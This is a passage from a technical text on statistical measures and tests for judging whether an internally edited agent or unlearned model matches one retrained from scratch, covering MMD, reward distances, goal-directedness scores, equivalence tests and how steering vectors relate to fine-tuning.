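The choice of kernel determines which differences MMD can measure. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, used MMD to check whether companies that offer a language model over the internet are running the version they advertise. One kernel gives 1 for identical texts and 0 for all others. With unlimited samples it would detect any difference, but long texts almost never match exactly, so in practice it detects little. A kernel that compares only whether answers are correct would reduce MMD to a comparison of success rates.

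Gao and colleagues had more success with a kernel based on the Hamming distance, which counts the positions at which two texts have the same token. They tested it on continuations of 25 short passages from Wikipedia, with an average of 10 samples per passage. The test detected compressed or watermarked models at a median rate of 77.4 percent across the kinds of alteration they tried.

This kernel compares how often each token appears at each position, but not which tokens occur together. Suppose one agent moves up-up or right-right with equal probability, and another moves up-right or right-up with equal probability. Both go up half the time at each step, so their MMD is zero, although they never produce the same run. The kernel can also exaggerate a difference. If the edited agent pauses for one step and then follows the reference agent's route, every later move appears one position late.

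Gao and colleagues also fine-tuned the language model Llama-3 8B on computer code and tested it on the Wikipedia passages. The test detected the change more than half the time after a single pass through the training data. Retraining can therefore change behaviour on tasks unrelated to the new objective. When it does, an edited agent that keeps its original behaviour on those tasks will differ from the fine-tuned reference, even if the two behave the same way on the new objective.

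A large MMD doesn't necessarily mean a large difference in ability. Across pairs of model versions, differences in accuracy on a coding test accounted for about 39 percent of the variation in MMD. The MMD between two versions of Llama-3.1 8B was large even though both solved under 10 percent of the problems, because one wrote plausible but faulty code and the other wrote nonsense. A small MMD can also be misleading. Ribero and colleagues point out that MMD suits smooth differences and may miss small or localised ones. It might therefore miss the failures of an edited agent that fails only at a rare junction.

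### The share of the gain recovered

The measures so far ignore how well the agents do at the target objective. The share of the gain recovered looks only at that:

share = (edited return − original return) / (retrained return − original return).

If the target reward gives 1 for going up at the common junction and 0 otherwise, the share is (0.80 − 0.40)/(0.90 − 0.40), or 80 percent. Adding the rare junction barely changes the share, which falls to 79 percent if the original agent also goes up there with probability 0.40.

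Comparing returns is easy to understand and needs no access to action probabilities, so it works even for agents with quite different designs. But equal returns don't imply equal policies. Suppose two routes of the same length lead to the target square, and the retrained agent always goes left while the edited agent always goes right. The edited agent earns 100 percent of the retrained agent's return, yet the total variation distance between their policies at the fork is 1, the maximum. This difference might be harmless, but if the right-hand route passes the cheese, the edited agent may still be seeking cheese, which its return would not show.

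The share of retraining's improvement that the edited agent achieves is also unstable when that improvement is small. If the original agent scores 0.88, the edited agent 0.89 and the retrained agent 0.90, the share is 50 percent, but an error of 0.01 in the edited agent's score could make it 0 or 100 percent. The share exceeds 100 percent if the edited agent outperforms the retrained one. The two agents then clearly behave differently, so the excess is not a better result for a researcher who wants them to match.

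### Agreement case by case

Two agents that each solve 80 of 100 mazes might fail in the same 20 mazes, so that their results agree in all 100, or have no failures in common, so that their results agree in only 60. If their failures were independent, their results would agree in about 68. Comparing results maze by maze, as Cao and Yang did input by input for unlearning, distinguishes these cases.

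The same idea applies to single decisions. The usual version takes each agent's most probable action:

agreement = share of test situations in which both agents have the same most probable action.

At the common junction, the edited and retrained agents both favour going up, so they count as agreeing fully, and the difference between 0.80 and 0.90 is ignored. The original agent favours going right, so it counts as disagreeing with both. But two agents that go up with probabilities 0.51 and 0.49 also count as disagreeing, even though they behave almost identically. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* describes a variant, surrogate churn, that takes the probabilities into account and has an adjustable setting that brings it closer to the all-or-nothing count.

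If the agents instead choose at random according to their probabilities, the edited and retrained agents make the same move 74 percent of the time. Much of the disagreement comes from the random choice itself, since two copies of the retrained agent would match only 82 percent of the time.

Yu and colleagues define retrain equivalence with a measure that uses the models' predicted probabilities. For each test item, they subtract one model's probabilities from the other's and add up the squared differences, then average these sums over all items. For the edited and retrained agents, the sum is 0.1² + 0.1², or 0.02, at the common junction and 1.28 at the rare one.

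### Distances between inferred rewards

Agents that behave alike in one environment may behave differently in another, so some researchers compare reward functions directly. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three destinations. A user prefers A to B and B to C, but the agent has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. It goes to A, as the user wishes. If A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the user's last choice.

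To use this idea on an edited agent, a researcher must first infer a reward from its behaviour, a task called inverse reinforcement learning. In principle, behavioural experiments can identify an agent's goal if the agent pursues it perfectly and the observer can place it in environments designed for the purpose. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes these assumptions as unlikely to hold for agents built from language models. Many rewards can also explain the same policy, and if nobody has seen the agent choose between B and C, no distance measure can recover its preference.

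Two reward functions can contain very different numbers and still favour the same behaviour, so comparing the numbers doesn't show how differently two agents will behave. Doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, and potential shaping does too. Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount factor and Φ can be any function that scores states. Over a whole run, these bonuses cancel except for a term that depends only on the starting state.

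Gleave and colleagues' distance, called EPIC, removes both effects. It first replaces each reward R by

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ],

where S, S′ and A are situations and actions drawn at random. Any shaping bonus cancels out of this expression. EPIC then computes the correlation c between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of moves, and the distance is √((1 − c)/2). Equivalent rewards are 0 apart, uncorrelated ones about 0.71 and opposite ones 1.

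A small EPIC distance limits how much return an agent can lose by optimising one reward instead of the other. The limit contains a factor K, which grows when the moves sampled to compute the distance under-represent those that the best policies make. If the researcher samples all moves equally, K can be as large as the number of actions times the square of the number of situations. For a maze with 256 squares and four actions, K could reach 262,144, so the limit may be too loose to be useful.

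Random sampling is also a problem in practice because it pairs situations that no single move connects. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that learned rewards can be inaccurate for moves unlike those in their training data.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, propose a family of distances that takes account of where each action actually leads. One version computes

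c(s, a) = average over next situations s′ of [ R(s, a, s′) − V(s) + γV(s′) ],

where V is the return that some fixed policy would expect from each situation. It then scales both results to the same size and measures the distance between them. The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. It also gives both an upper and a lower limit on the worst-case loss from using the wrong reward, relative to the range of possible returns, whereas EPIC gives neither. Over 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, this version had a correlation of 0.856 with the actual loss, compared with 0.778 for EPIC.

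These values are harder to estimate in larger environments. Skalse and colleagues compared several rewards for a simulated robot arm. They estimated a distance of 0.90 between two equivalent rewards, whose true distance was zero, and 1.71 between two opposite rewards. The estimates ranked the pairs correctly, but the raw numbers were wrong, probably because sampling errors add up instead of cancelling. Anyone using such a distance on an edited agent should first measure it between two rewards known to be equivalent.

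### Scores of goal-directedness

Another approach starts with a proposed goal and asks how well it predicts the agent's actions. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, call their score maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It compares the agent with softened optimal policies π_β, which favour better actions more strongly as β increases:

MEG = largest value, over all β, of the average over runs of the sum over steps of [ ln π_β(a | s) − ln(1/number of actions) ].

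A score of zero means that the goal predicts the agent's actions no better than chance. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that can go left or right and moves towards some cheese with probability 0.8. The best-fitting softened policy also moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8, which gives a score of 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

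For the goal of going up at the common junction, the original agent scores 0.02, the edited agent 0.19 and the retrained agent 0.37. The score adjusts β to suit each agent, so it allows for clumsiness and is a useful supplement when the retrained agent is more skilled than the edited one. But it doesn't distinguish pursuing a goal from avoiding it. At the rare junction alone, the edited agent goes up with probability 0.10 but also scores 0.37. MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the score negative when an agent does worse than chance at the goal, which would fix this.

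The MEG score also depends on the task. In a small grid environment, enlarging the target area made the goal easier and lowered the scores of optimal agents, because doing well at an easy task is weaker evidence that an agent is pursuing the goal. Two almost identical policies can also receive very different scores if they differ at the starting position and so spend their time in different places. MEG scores are therefore comparable only between agents tested on the same task, and even then the researcher should check where each agent spends its time.

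Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such score can be objective. In one of their examples, a black hole replaces the cheese and pulls the mouse in no matter how the mouse moves, so random movement works as well as any strategy. Whether the mouse counts as pursuing the black hole then depends on how the model is set up. They also ask how to distinguish a goal from a slightly more detailed one, such as winning a tennis match from winning it by a certain margin. They conclude that a score measures only the fit between a system and the model someone has chosen for it.

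The objection matters less when comparing two agents than when judging one, because the researcher can apply the same model to both the edited and retrained agents. But the comparison can still miss details. An edited agent whose goal is to reach the square and a retrained agent whose goal is to reach it within 20 steps may get the same score for "reach the square", and the researcher will find the difference only by testing for it.

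## Deciding whether the difference is small enough

A distance of 0.05 nats between an edited agent and a retrained one might mean that the edit worked as well as possible or that it did almost nothing. To tell which, a researcher has to compare it with how far retrained agents differ from one another across random seeds and with how far the original agent is from the retrained ones.

### A worked case

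Suppose a researcher trains five agents on the target objective with different seeds. Any two of them are between 0.02 and 0.06 nats apart, with an average of 0.04, and the original agent is 0.55 nats from them. If an edited agent is 0.05 nats from them, it is within the range expected from changing the seed, so its distance doesn't distinguish it from a retrained agent. A distance of 0.20 nats would be more than three times the largest distance between two retrained agents, and random variation in training can't plausibly explain that.

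Both verdicts could change on another task. If retrained agents differed from one another by 0.15 to 0.25 nats, an edited agent at a distance of 0.20 would be within that normal variation. If the original agent were only 0.06 nats from the retrained ones, an edit that brought it to 0.05 would have barely moved it closer to them.

Measured by KL, the agent at 0.20 nats is 64 percent closer to the retrained agents than the original is, but KL shrinks faster than the gap in probabilities. At the common junction, the retrained agents go up with probability 0.90 and the original with probability 0.40. An agent 0.20 nats from the retrained ones goes up with probability 0.62, which is less than halfway from the original to the retrained agents. An agent at 0.05 nats goes up with probability 0.78.

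In their unlearning experiments, Georgiev and colleagues scored fully retrained models and a "do nothing" baseline, the unchanged original model, alongside each method. Earlier unlearning methods often did worse overall than doing nothing, which a table of raw distances without that baseline would not have shown.

Unreliable training widens the seed spread, so if two of the five retrained agents never learned the task, almost any edited agent would fall inside it. The researcher should therefore decide beforehand what return a retrained agent must reach to be included in the comparison. Five agents also give only a rough idea of the spread. A sixth agent trained in the same way would have a one in six chance of being the most distant of all. With this kind of ranking, the researcher needs at least 19 retrained agents to call a single edited agent an outlier with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent.

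### The permutation test

A researcher who can produce several edited agents, for instance by applying the same edit to several original agents, can use a permutation test to compare them with a group of retrained agents. Ribero and colleagues use this test, and its basic form is as follows.

1. Run every edited and every retrained agent in the same test situations and record what each one does.
2. Compute a number T that says how different the two groups are, such as the difference between their averages or the MMD.
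3. Put all the agents in one pool, deal them at random into two groups of the same sizes as before, and compute T again.
4. Repeat the shuffle B times, and compute p = (1 + number of shuffles in which T was at least as large as the real one) / (B + 1).
5. Conclude that the groups differ if p is at most α, usually 0.05.

If the edited and retrained agents come from the same distribution, the labels "edited" and "retrained" are arbitrary, and the real T is no more likely to be extreme than any shuffled one. The false-alarm rate is therefore at most α for any number of agents and any choice of T. The researcher can also combine several versions of the measure, as Ribero and colleagues do with kernels of different widths, as long as they are combined the same way for every shuffle.

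Suppose four edited agents go up at the junction with probabilities 0.78, 0.80, 0.82 and 0.84, and four retrained agents with probabilities 0.88, 0.90, 0.91 and 0.93. The group averages differ by 0.095. There are 70 ways to divide eight agents into two groups of four, and only the actual division and the one with the groups swapped give a difference that large. So p is 2/70, or about 0.03, and the difference is significant at the usual 0.05 level. With three agents in each group there are only 20 divisions, so p can't fall below 0.10 and no difference can be significant at that level.

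The shuffle needs to move whole agents, not individual decisions. If a researcher recorded 100,000 decisions from each of one edited and one retrained agent and shuffled those, the test would only show whether these two agents differ. With that much data, it would almost certainly distinguish an agent that goes up with probability 0.90 from one that goes up with probability 0.89, but two retrained agents with different seeds can easily differ by that much.

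### Why finding no difference is not enough

A permutation test limits how often it raises a false alarm, but not how often it misses a real difference. In privacy research, Ribero and colleagues tested six programs that should have added enough random noise to protect individuals' data but didn't. One gives no finite guarantee of privacy. Their test caught it in 9.5 percent of trials with 500 samples from each distribution, and in 17.5 percent with 5,000. A test that flagged programs at random would have caught it in 5 percent.

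The same applies to edited agents, and if "no significant difference" counts as passing, the easiest way to pass is to test few agents in few situations.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. It starts from the assumption that the groups differ by at least some margin, and the researcher has to gather enough evidence to reject that assumption. Drug regulators use this reasoning to decide whether a generic medicine matches the original. For edited agents, a suitable quantity is the excess distance:

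excess = average distance between edited and retrained agents − average distance between retrained agents.

In the worked case, the excess is 0.01 nats for edited agents at 0.05 and 0.16 nats for edited agents at 0.20. The researcher chooses a margin before looking at the results, estimates the excess, and puts a 90 percent confidence interval around the estimate. The edited agents count as equivalent if the whole interval lies below the margin, which keeps the chance of wrongly declaring equivalence at about 5 percent. The table shows possible results with a margin of 0.02 nats.

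| Excess distance (90% interval) | Test for a difference | Test for equivalence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (−0.01 to 0.03) | None found | Not established |
| 0.01 (0.005 to 0.015) | Found | Established |
| 0.16 (0.13 to 0.19) | Found | Not established |

The top two rows have the same estimate and differ only in the amount of data. With little data, the edited agents pass the difference test only because there is too little evidence to detect a difference, and the equivalence test is inconclusive. With more data, the groups are detectably different but still close enough.

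The excess can also be negative. For example, if the edited agents all behave like the average retrained agent, they are closer to the retrained agents than the retrained agents are to one another.

The verdict depends on the margin, the largest difference that counts as small enough, which can't be determined by statistics alone. If the researcher chooses it after seeing the results, any result can pass. The margin can be based on how much retrained agents differ across random seeds, but differences of that size aren't always harmless. By Pinsker's inequality, two agents with a KL divergence of 0.06 nats may choose different actions up to 17 percent of the time. Where a single wrong action could do serious harm, the margin should be based on the harm a difference would cause, even if that makes it narrower than the gap between two retrained agents.

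### Epsilon and delta

Research on unlearning has a formal definition of "close enough" that uses two tolerances, ε and δ. It derives from differential privacy, a standard for how much a published result may reveal about one person's data. In the form that Triantafillou and colleagues give it, with edited agents in place of unlearned models, both of these must hold for every set R of possible agents:

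P(retrained agent is in R) ≤ e^ε × P(edited agent is in R) + δ,

P(edited agent is in R) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained agent is in R) + δ.

The probabilities are over random seeds, so the definition applies to an editing method, not to a single edited agent. For example, R could be the set of agents that sometimes walk past the cheese to the top-right corner. If 10 percent of retrained agents do this, then with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, between 8.1 and 12.1 percent of edited agents must do it.

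Roughly, ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ allows rare exceptions to that limit. If no retrained agent walks past the cheese, δ = 0.01 allows up to 1 percent of edited agents to do so, and δ = 0 allows none. When ε is zero, the smallest δ that works is the total variation distance between the two distributions of agents. When both are zero, the distributions must be identical.

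Nobody can check every set R, so Triantafillou and colleagues estimate ε from the success of an attacker who sees a model's output and guesses whether the model is unlearned or retrained. Let a be the share of retrained models that the attacker takes for unlearned ones, and b the share of unlearned models that the attacker takes for retrained ones. The estimate of ε is the larger of

ln((1 − δ − a)/b) and ln((1 − δ − b)/a).

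With δ = 0, an attacker who is wrong 20 percent of the time in both directions gives ln 4, or 1.39, and one who does no better than chance gives zero. A weak attacker's failure proves little, so the researchers try many attacks on each deleted example and keep the most successful. Some attacks guess according to whether the output is above a threshold. Others check whether it lies between two thresholds, because some unlearning methods produce more sharply peaked outputs than others.

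These estimates require a lot of compute. The competition used 512 unlearned and 512 retrained models, and the most thorough version of the analysis requires training 1,024 new models of each kind for every estimate. Versions that need less compute mostly ranked the methods in the same order, except for the one used in the competition. It made all the unlearned models from a single original and underrated a method that added no noise of its own. Researchers who edit agents risk the same error if they start from only one original agent.

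Comparing average accuracy on the deleted examples takes far less computation than the full comparison, but Triantafillou and colleagues found it a poor substitute. Several methods with similar gaps in accuracy scored very differently on the full comparison.

### KLoM

KLoM, short for "KL divergence of margins", is the measure that Georgiev and colleagues devised as a more practical version of the ε-δ definition. A classifier's margin says how strongly it favours the correct answer over the alternatives. For each input x,

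KLoM(x) = KL( margins of retrained models on x, margins of unlearned models on x ).

Both distributions are over many trained models. Comparing outputs avoids comparing distributions over millions of weights, and KL divergence is easier to estimate than the worst-case divergence in the ε-δ definition. The 95th percentile over inputs is reported along with the average, which reveals whether a method works on most inputs but fails badly on a few.

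KLoM differs from the KL between two agents' action probabilities because the seed spread is built into it. For instance, suppose the log-odds of going up at the junction average 2.2 among retrained agents and 1.4 among edited agents, which correspond to probabilities of about 0.90 and 0.80. If the log-odds follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s in both groups, the divergence is

(2.2 − 1.4)² / (2s²).

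The same gap adds 3.6 nats to KLoM when s, the standard deviation across retrained agents, is 0.3, but only 0.4 nats when s is 0.9. Reducing s to a third therefore makes the gap's contribution nine times as large. KLoM also increases when edited agents vary less than retrained agents do, even if each edited agent behaves like a typical retrained one.

An older test checks whether a model's outputs on deleted examples resemble its outputs on examples it was never trained on. A model that predicts at random passes that test, because its outputs are random on both kinds of example, but it fails KLoM, because retrained models don't predict at random.

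### When proper retraining fails

A strict comparison can reject even a model that someone has retrained properly, as Ribero and colleagues demonstrated with a small image classifier. They deleted ten random images from its training data and applied four simple unlearning methods:

- Fine-tuning continued training on the remaining images.
- Pruning removed the units that responded most to the deleted images.
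- Selective synaptic dampening weakened the weights that mattered most for the deleted images.
- Random labelling trained the model on the deleted images with random labels, then fine-tuned it on the rest.

They also retrained models from scratch on the remaining images in two slightly different ways, with half as many passes through the data or with batches of 256 images instead of 128. These models were never trained on the deleted images, so they had nothing to unlearn.

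The researchers compared each group with models retrained in the standard way, using 500 models per group and ten repetitions. For ε = 0, they used several statistics, including MMD and KALE (a smoothed estimate of KL). For ε = 0.1, they used the hockey-stick divergence, which is the largest value of P(R) − e^ε × Q(R) over all sets R. This value is the smallest δ that satisfies one of the two inequalities. The table gives the share of repetitions in which each test found a difference.

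| Models compared with standard retraining | MMD, ε = 0 | KALE, ε = 0 | Hockey-stick, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Pruned | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Dampened | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Random labels | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Retrained, half the passes | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Retrained, larger batches | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

MMD rejected every method, including both kinds of proper retraining. KALE failed to detect most of the differences that MMD detected in every trial, so whether a method passes can depend as much on the statistic as on the method. Allowing a tolerance of ε = 0.1 did not help much. Models trained without the ten images failed every time if they had trained for half as long, while pruned models, which were first trained on those images, nearly always passed.

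Ribero and colleagues conclude that the tests gave correct results about the distributions but addressed the wrong hypothesis. A better hypothesis would be that the unlearned models match models retrained by some legitimate procedure, whatever its settings, much as Cao and Yang accepted a match with any one of the possible retrained systems. Nobody yet has a practical test for this.

### How closely retrained models agree

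*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much the training procedure matters for language models. The researchers fine-tuned models to follow one value at a time, such as giving honest feedback on creative work, and measured how this changed the models' adherence to 66 values. They did this for 49 values, using four base models from two families and two training methods. Supervised fine-tuning trained the models to imitate written examples, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) trained them to favour the better of two answers. Each combination of base model and method produced a 49-by-66 grid of effects.

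The researchers then correlated the grids, leaving out each value's effect on itself. The average correlation was 0.76. Between different base models trained by the same method, it ranged from 0.87 to 0.94. Between supervised fine-tuning and DPO, it ranged from 0.58 to 0.69, and it was no higher when both methods started from the same family and size of model. So the side effects depended more on the training method than on the base model. The training algorithm alone doesn't explain the gap, because the two methods also used different data and DPO started from models that had already had some neutral fine-tuning.

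Suppose an edited model's side effects correlate at 0.65 with those of a model trained by DPO. That is clearly too low if the standard is how well DPO models correlate with each other, but it is about as high as the correlation between DPO models and models that learned the same values by supervised fine-tuning. The right standard depends on whether the claim is that the edit matches one particular training procedure or retraining in general. Liu and colleagues used rank correlations, which ignore the size of the effects, so two models could correlate at 0.9 even if one changed much more than the other. They also didn't report how much grids differ when only the seed changes, which would be the natural lower bound for such a comparison.

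### The relative test

Since proper retraining can fail a strict comparison, and some unlearning methods can't in general match retraining at all, Ribero and colleagues propose a relative test. It starts from the assumption that unlearning worked, in the sense that

MMD(unlearned, retrained) ≤ MMD(unlearned, original),

and rejects this only if the unlearned models are significantly closer to the original ones.

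The method comes from Bounliphone, Belilovsky and colleagues (2015), in *A Test of Relative Similarity for Model Selection in Generative Models*, who wanted to know which of two image generators produces images more like real ones. When they varied how many images one generator had trained on, the test generally favoured the one with more training data, as it should. For edited agents, the test computes

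z = [ MMD(edited, retrained) − MMD(edited, original) ] / standard error,

and rejects success at the 5 percent level if z is above 1.64. The same edited agents enter both distances, so the two estimates tend to rise and fall together. The standard error takes this into account, and Bounliphone and colleagues found that doing so detected differences better than splitting the sample in two to keep the estimates independent. Their derivation assumes that the edited agents differ from both other groups, so it doesn't strictly cover an edit that matches retraining perfectly.

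In the image-classifier experiment, the relative test never rejected either kind of retrained model. It always rejected fine-tuning, pruning and dampening, but never random labelling. Ribero and colleagues warn against using these results to rank the methods, because they tested simplified versions.

The relative test fixes the problem with proper retraining, but in exchange, passing it does not show that the edited agent is close to the retrained one. The verdicts below are for the junction where the original agent goes up with probability 0.40 and the retrained agents go up with probability 0.90.

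| Edited agent goes up with probability | Distance from retrained agents (nats) | Inside the seed spread | Closer to retrained than to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.78 | 0.05 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.70 | 0.12 | No | Yes |
| 0.62 | 0.20 | No | No |

The agent at 0.70 passes the relative test even though it goes the wrong way three times as often as the retrained agents. An edit that breaks the agent can also pass. If the edited agent stands still, which neither of the others ever does, it is about equally far from both, so the test gives no reason to reject it.

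The test is also easier to pass when the goal changes than when training data is deleted. Deleting ten images hardly changes a classifier, so the original and retrained models are close together, and an unlearned model has to be very near the retrained one to pass. A new goal can put the original agent far from the retrained agents, and then even a crude edit may produce an agent that is closer to them than to the original.

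Finally, an edit passes whenever the test fails to reject success, so having too little data again makes passing easier. The researcher can instead reverse the hypothesis and require evidence that the edited agents are closer to the retrained agents than to the original. The requirement can also be stricter, for example that the distance to the retrained agents is at most a tenth of the distance to the original. Neither change shows that the remaining difference is harmless, so an equivalence test with a fixed margin is still worth running wherever there are enough retrained agents.

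## When an internal edit can reproduce retraining

Even the best-tuned edit may be unable to match a retrained agent, because adding to activations and changing weights are different operations. The mathematics shows when the two operations can have the same effect.

### Fixed vectors and weight changes

A layer of a network multiplies its input z by a table of weights W. If retraining changes W by ΔW, the layer's output becomes

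(W + ΔW)z = Wz + ΔWz.

The added term ΔWz depends on the input, whereas a fixed steering vector v gives Wz + v, which adds the same vector for every input.

Suppose one entry of z in a maze agent is 1 when the target square is above the agent and −1 when it is below. A weight change can add 2 to the score for going up when the target is above and subtract 2 when it is below, but a fixed vector that adds 2 to that score does so in both cases.

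A rank-one weight change is more flexible than a fixed vector but less flexible than an unrestricted weight change. It has the form ΔW = baᵀ, where a and b are vectors, so it adds (a · z)b to the output. The direction b is fixed, but its strength a · z varies with the input and can be negative, so the change can push the agent up or down depending on where the target is. Pushing it left or right depending on another entry of z requires a second direction, and therefore a rank-two change. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common low-compute form of fine-tuning, limits ΔW to a small rank such as 8 or 64.

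A rank-one change acts like adding a fixed vector wherever a · z is roughly constant, which may be true only in the test situations. For example, if the target is above the agent in every test maze, the two kinds of edit look identical.

### Steering before or after a gated layer

Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, compared steering with fine-tuning in the gated layers that most current language models contain. A gated layer takes an input h and computes

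GLU(h) = W_d m, where m = φ(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h).

The symbol ⊙ means entrywise multiplication, and φ is a simple nonlinear function. The gate φ(W_g h) scales each entry of W_u h, and W_d maps the result m to the layer's output.

Write g for W_g h and u for W_u h. Shifting the input by a small amount Δh changes the output by approximately

W_d [ φ′(g) ⊙ u ⊙ (W_g Δh) + φ(g) ⊙ (W_u Δh) ],

where φ′ is the slope of φ. Fine-tuning all three tables of weights by small amounts changes the output by approximately

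(ΔW_d)m + W_d [ φ′(g) ⊙ u ⊙ (ΔW_g h) + φ(g) ⊙ (ΔW_u h) ].

Both are first-order approximations, which leave out products of small changes.

The parts in square brackets have the same form, but steering before the layer has no counterpart to (ΔW_d)m. Suppose one entry of m is high when the cheese is near, and W_d turns this into a push to the right. Fine-tuning W_d can make it a push upwards, whereas steering before the layer can only change m. Steering after the layer can supply the missing term because it adds directly to the output.

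This compares the expressions term by term. For a single input, a shift before the layer might still produce the right total, but that shift might have to be so large that the approximation fails.

### Steering after the whole block

To compare places to steer, Adila and colleagues define an "oracle" shift for each input:

δh_oracle = fine-tuned activations − original activations.

Adding this shift reproduces the fine-tuned model's activations exactly at that point. A steering method has to approximate this shift, but computing it requires the fine-tuned model, so adding it directly isn't a practical method.

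The gated layer is one part of a transformer block, the repeating unit of a language model. The block's output is the sum

h + Attn(h) + GLU(h + Attn(h)),

where h is now the block's input and Attn is attention, which brings in information from other tokens. In a small Llama model, the gated layer's output had only 40 to 70 percent of the magnitude of the block's output, depending on the layer. A shift computed from the gated layer alone therefore ignores much of what the block passes on, and Adila and colleagues steer after the whole sum instead.

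A fixed vector has the same effect whether it is added directly after the gated layer or after the block, unless the model rescales the gated layer's output before adding it. The position does matter for an adapter, a small trained function that computes the shift from the activations it receives. In the extreme case where the gated layer always outputs zero, an adapter directly after it can add only a constant, while an adapter after the block can still respond to the input.

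The adapter after the block does have one disadvantage, which is that it receives the gated layer's output mixed with everything else. Adila and colleagues calculate how well it can copy a linear adapter placed directly after the gated layer. The smallest possible squared error, relative to the size of the shift, is

sum over i of (σᵢ² / sum of all σⱼ²) × sin²θᵢ.

Here σᵢ is the size of the i-th component of the shift. The angle θᵢ measures how far that component's pattern across inputs lies from the patterns in the block's output. The error is small if the gated layer roughly preserves which inputs are similar to one another.

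### How close steering came to full fine-tuning

Adila and colleagues placed a rank-8 linear adapter after every block and trained the adapters on six benchmarks of reading, reasoning and arithmetic. Their average accuracy was within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning, with about 0.04 percent as many trainable parameters. The adapters' edits depend on the input, so the result doesn't apply to fixed vectors, which the researchers tested separately. The table gives the average difference from full fine-tuning for three models, in percentage points.

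| Model | Fixed vectors | Rank-1 adapters | Rank-8 adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −2.6 | −2.8 | −0.2 |
| Gemma 3 1B | −4.7 | −1.5 | −0.7 |
| Qwen 3 4B | −3.4 | −2.4 | −0.9 |

For Llama 3.1 8B, the largest model, fixed vectors trailed full fine-tuning by 1.7 points on average. The gap varied widely between tasks. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, Gemma scored 74.2 percent with fixed vectors, 83.1 percent with rank-1 adapters and 83.3 percent with full fine-tuning, so letting the strength vary closed nearly the whole gap. On evaluating nested lists of operations, Qwen trailed by 11.8 points with fixed vectors and 13.5 with rank-1 adapters, but only 3.1 with rank-8 adapters.

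Adila and colleagues ran full fine-tuning only once per task, so it is unclear which of these gaps exceed the variation between random seeds. They also trained the adapters on the tasks themselves rather than to imitate the fine-tuned model, so the adapted and fine-tuned models may give different answers.

### Functions that only one method can produce

Adila and colleagues also prove that steering and fine-tuning can produce different functions. They simplify a block to x + WF(x), where F(x) is a fixed set of features computed from x. Fine-tuning W changes only the second term, so it can't rescale x unless some combination of the features equals x. A linear adapter after the block acts on the sum, so it can't treat x and WF(x) separately when both lie along the same direction.

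In their two-dimensional example, x is a single number, F(x) is x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, and the original block outputs (x + F(x), 0). The two methods can reach these outputs:

- Fine-tuning gives (x + α₁F(x), α₂F(x)).
- Steering gives (β₁(x + F(x)), β₂(x + F(x))).

Suppose the target for the first coordinate is 2x + F(x), which is 3 at x = 1 and −2 at x = −1. Fine-tuning alone can't reach it, because F(−1) = 0 and the output at x = −1 therefore stays at −1. Steering alone gives 2β₁ at x = 1 and −β₁ at x = −1, so it fails because β₁ would have to be both 1.5 and 2. Adding a fixed vector also fails, because it would have to add 1 at x = 1 and subtract 1 at x = −1. Fine-tuning and steering can reach the target together if fine-tuning halves the weight on F(x) and steering then doubles x + F(x)/2.

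The proof depends on keeping F fixed. Ordinary fine-tuning also changes the features, and with a suitable second feature it could reach this target on its own. In practice, the two methods often seem to find similar changes. When Adila and colleagues trained a LoRA weight change and an adapter together, both learned nearly the same directions early in training. Forcing them to learn different directions improved results on some tasks but not others.

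### Translating a weight change into vectors

A researcher who already has a weight change can try to convert it into a steering vector. Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, do this by scaling the weight change by a strength s and measuring how the activations start to move as s rises from zero:

h(x, s) ≈ h(x, 0) + s × (rate of change of h at s = 0).

The error is at most ½Cs², where C measures how sharply the response curves as s changes. The rate of change depends on the input x, so Kunda and colleagues average it over many prompts to get one vector. Averaging adds a mean squared error of at most L²Q²/2, where L is the largest distance between two inputs and Q is the most the rate changes per unit of distance between inputs. The translation therefore works well if the network responds to the weight change almost linearly and in almost the same way for every prompt.

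They tested it on three writing styles: elaborate analogies, bullet points and archaic language. For each style they trained a LoRA weight change, then compared adding the weight changes with adding the translated vectors at every layer. They used a classifier to measure how often the text had the requested styles, alone and in combination.

| Model | Weight changes | Translated vectors |
|---|---|---|
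| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 89.4% | 76.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 76.7% | 32.6% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 68.5% | 33.7% |

Mistral's score on analogies fell from 77.5 to 0.3 percent. Steering a single layer averaged 42.6 percent across the three models, compared with 78.2 percent for the weight changes. Combining the weight changes in a way that reduced both kinds of error raised the single-layer average to 46.4 percent, but nearly all of the improvement came from Qwen.

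A fixed vector might still work despite these failures, because averaging is a crude way to find one. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* reports much better results in image generators with vectors fitted to the retrained model's output.

### How a constant shift can act differently on each input

A vector that is the same for every input can still affect inputs differently, because later layers combine it with activations that depend on the input. The image-generator study derives this for attention. Each token has a query q, a key k and a value. A token averages the other tokens' values, with weights proportional to exp(q · k/√d), where q is its own query, k is the other token's key and d is the number of entries in the query.

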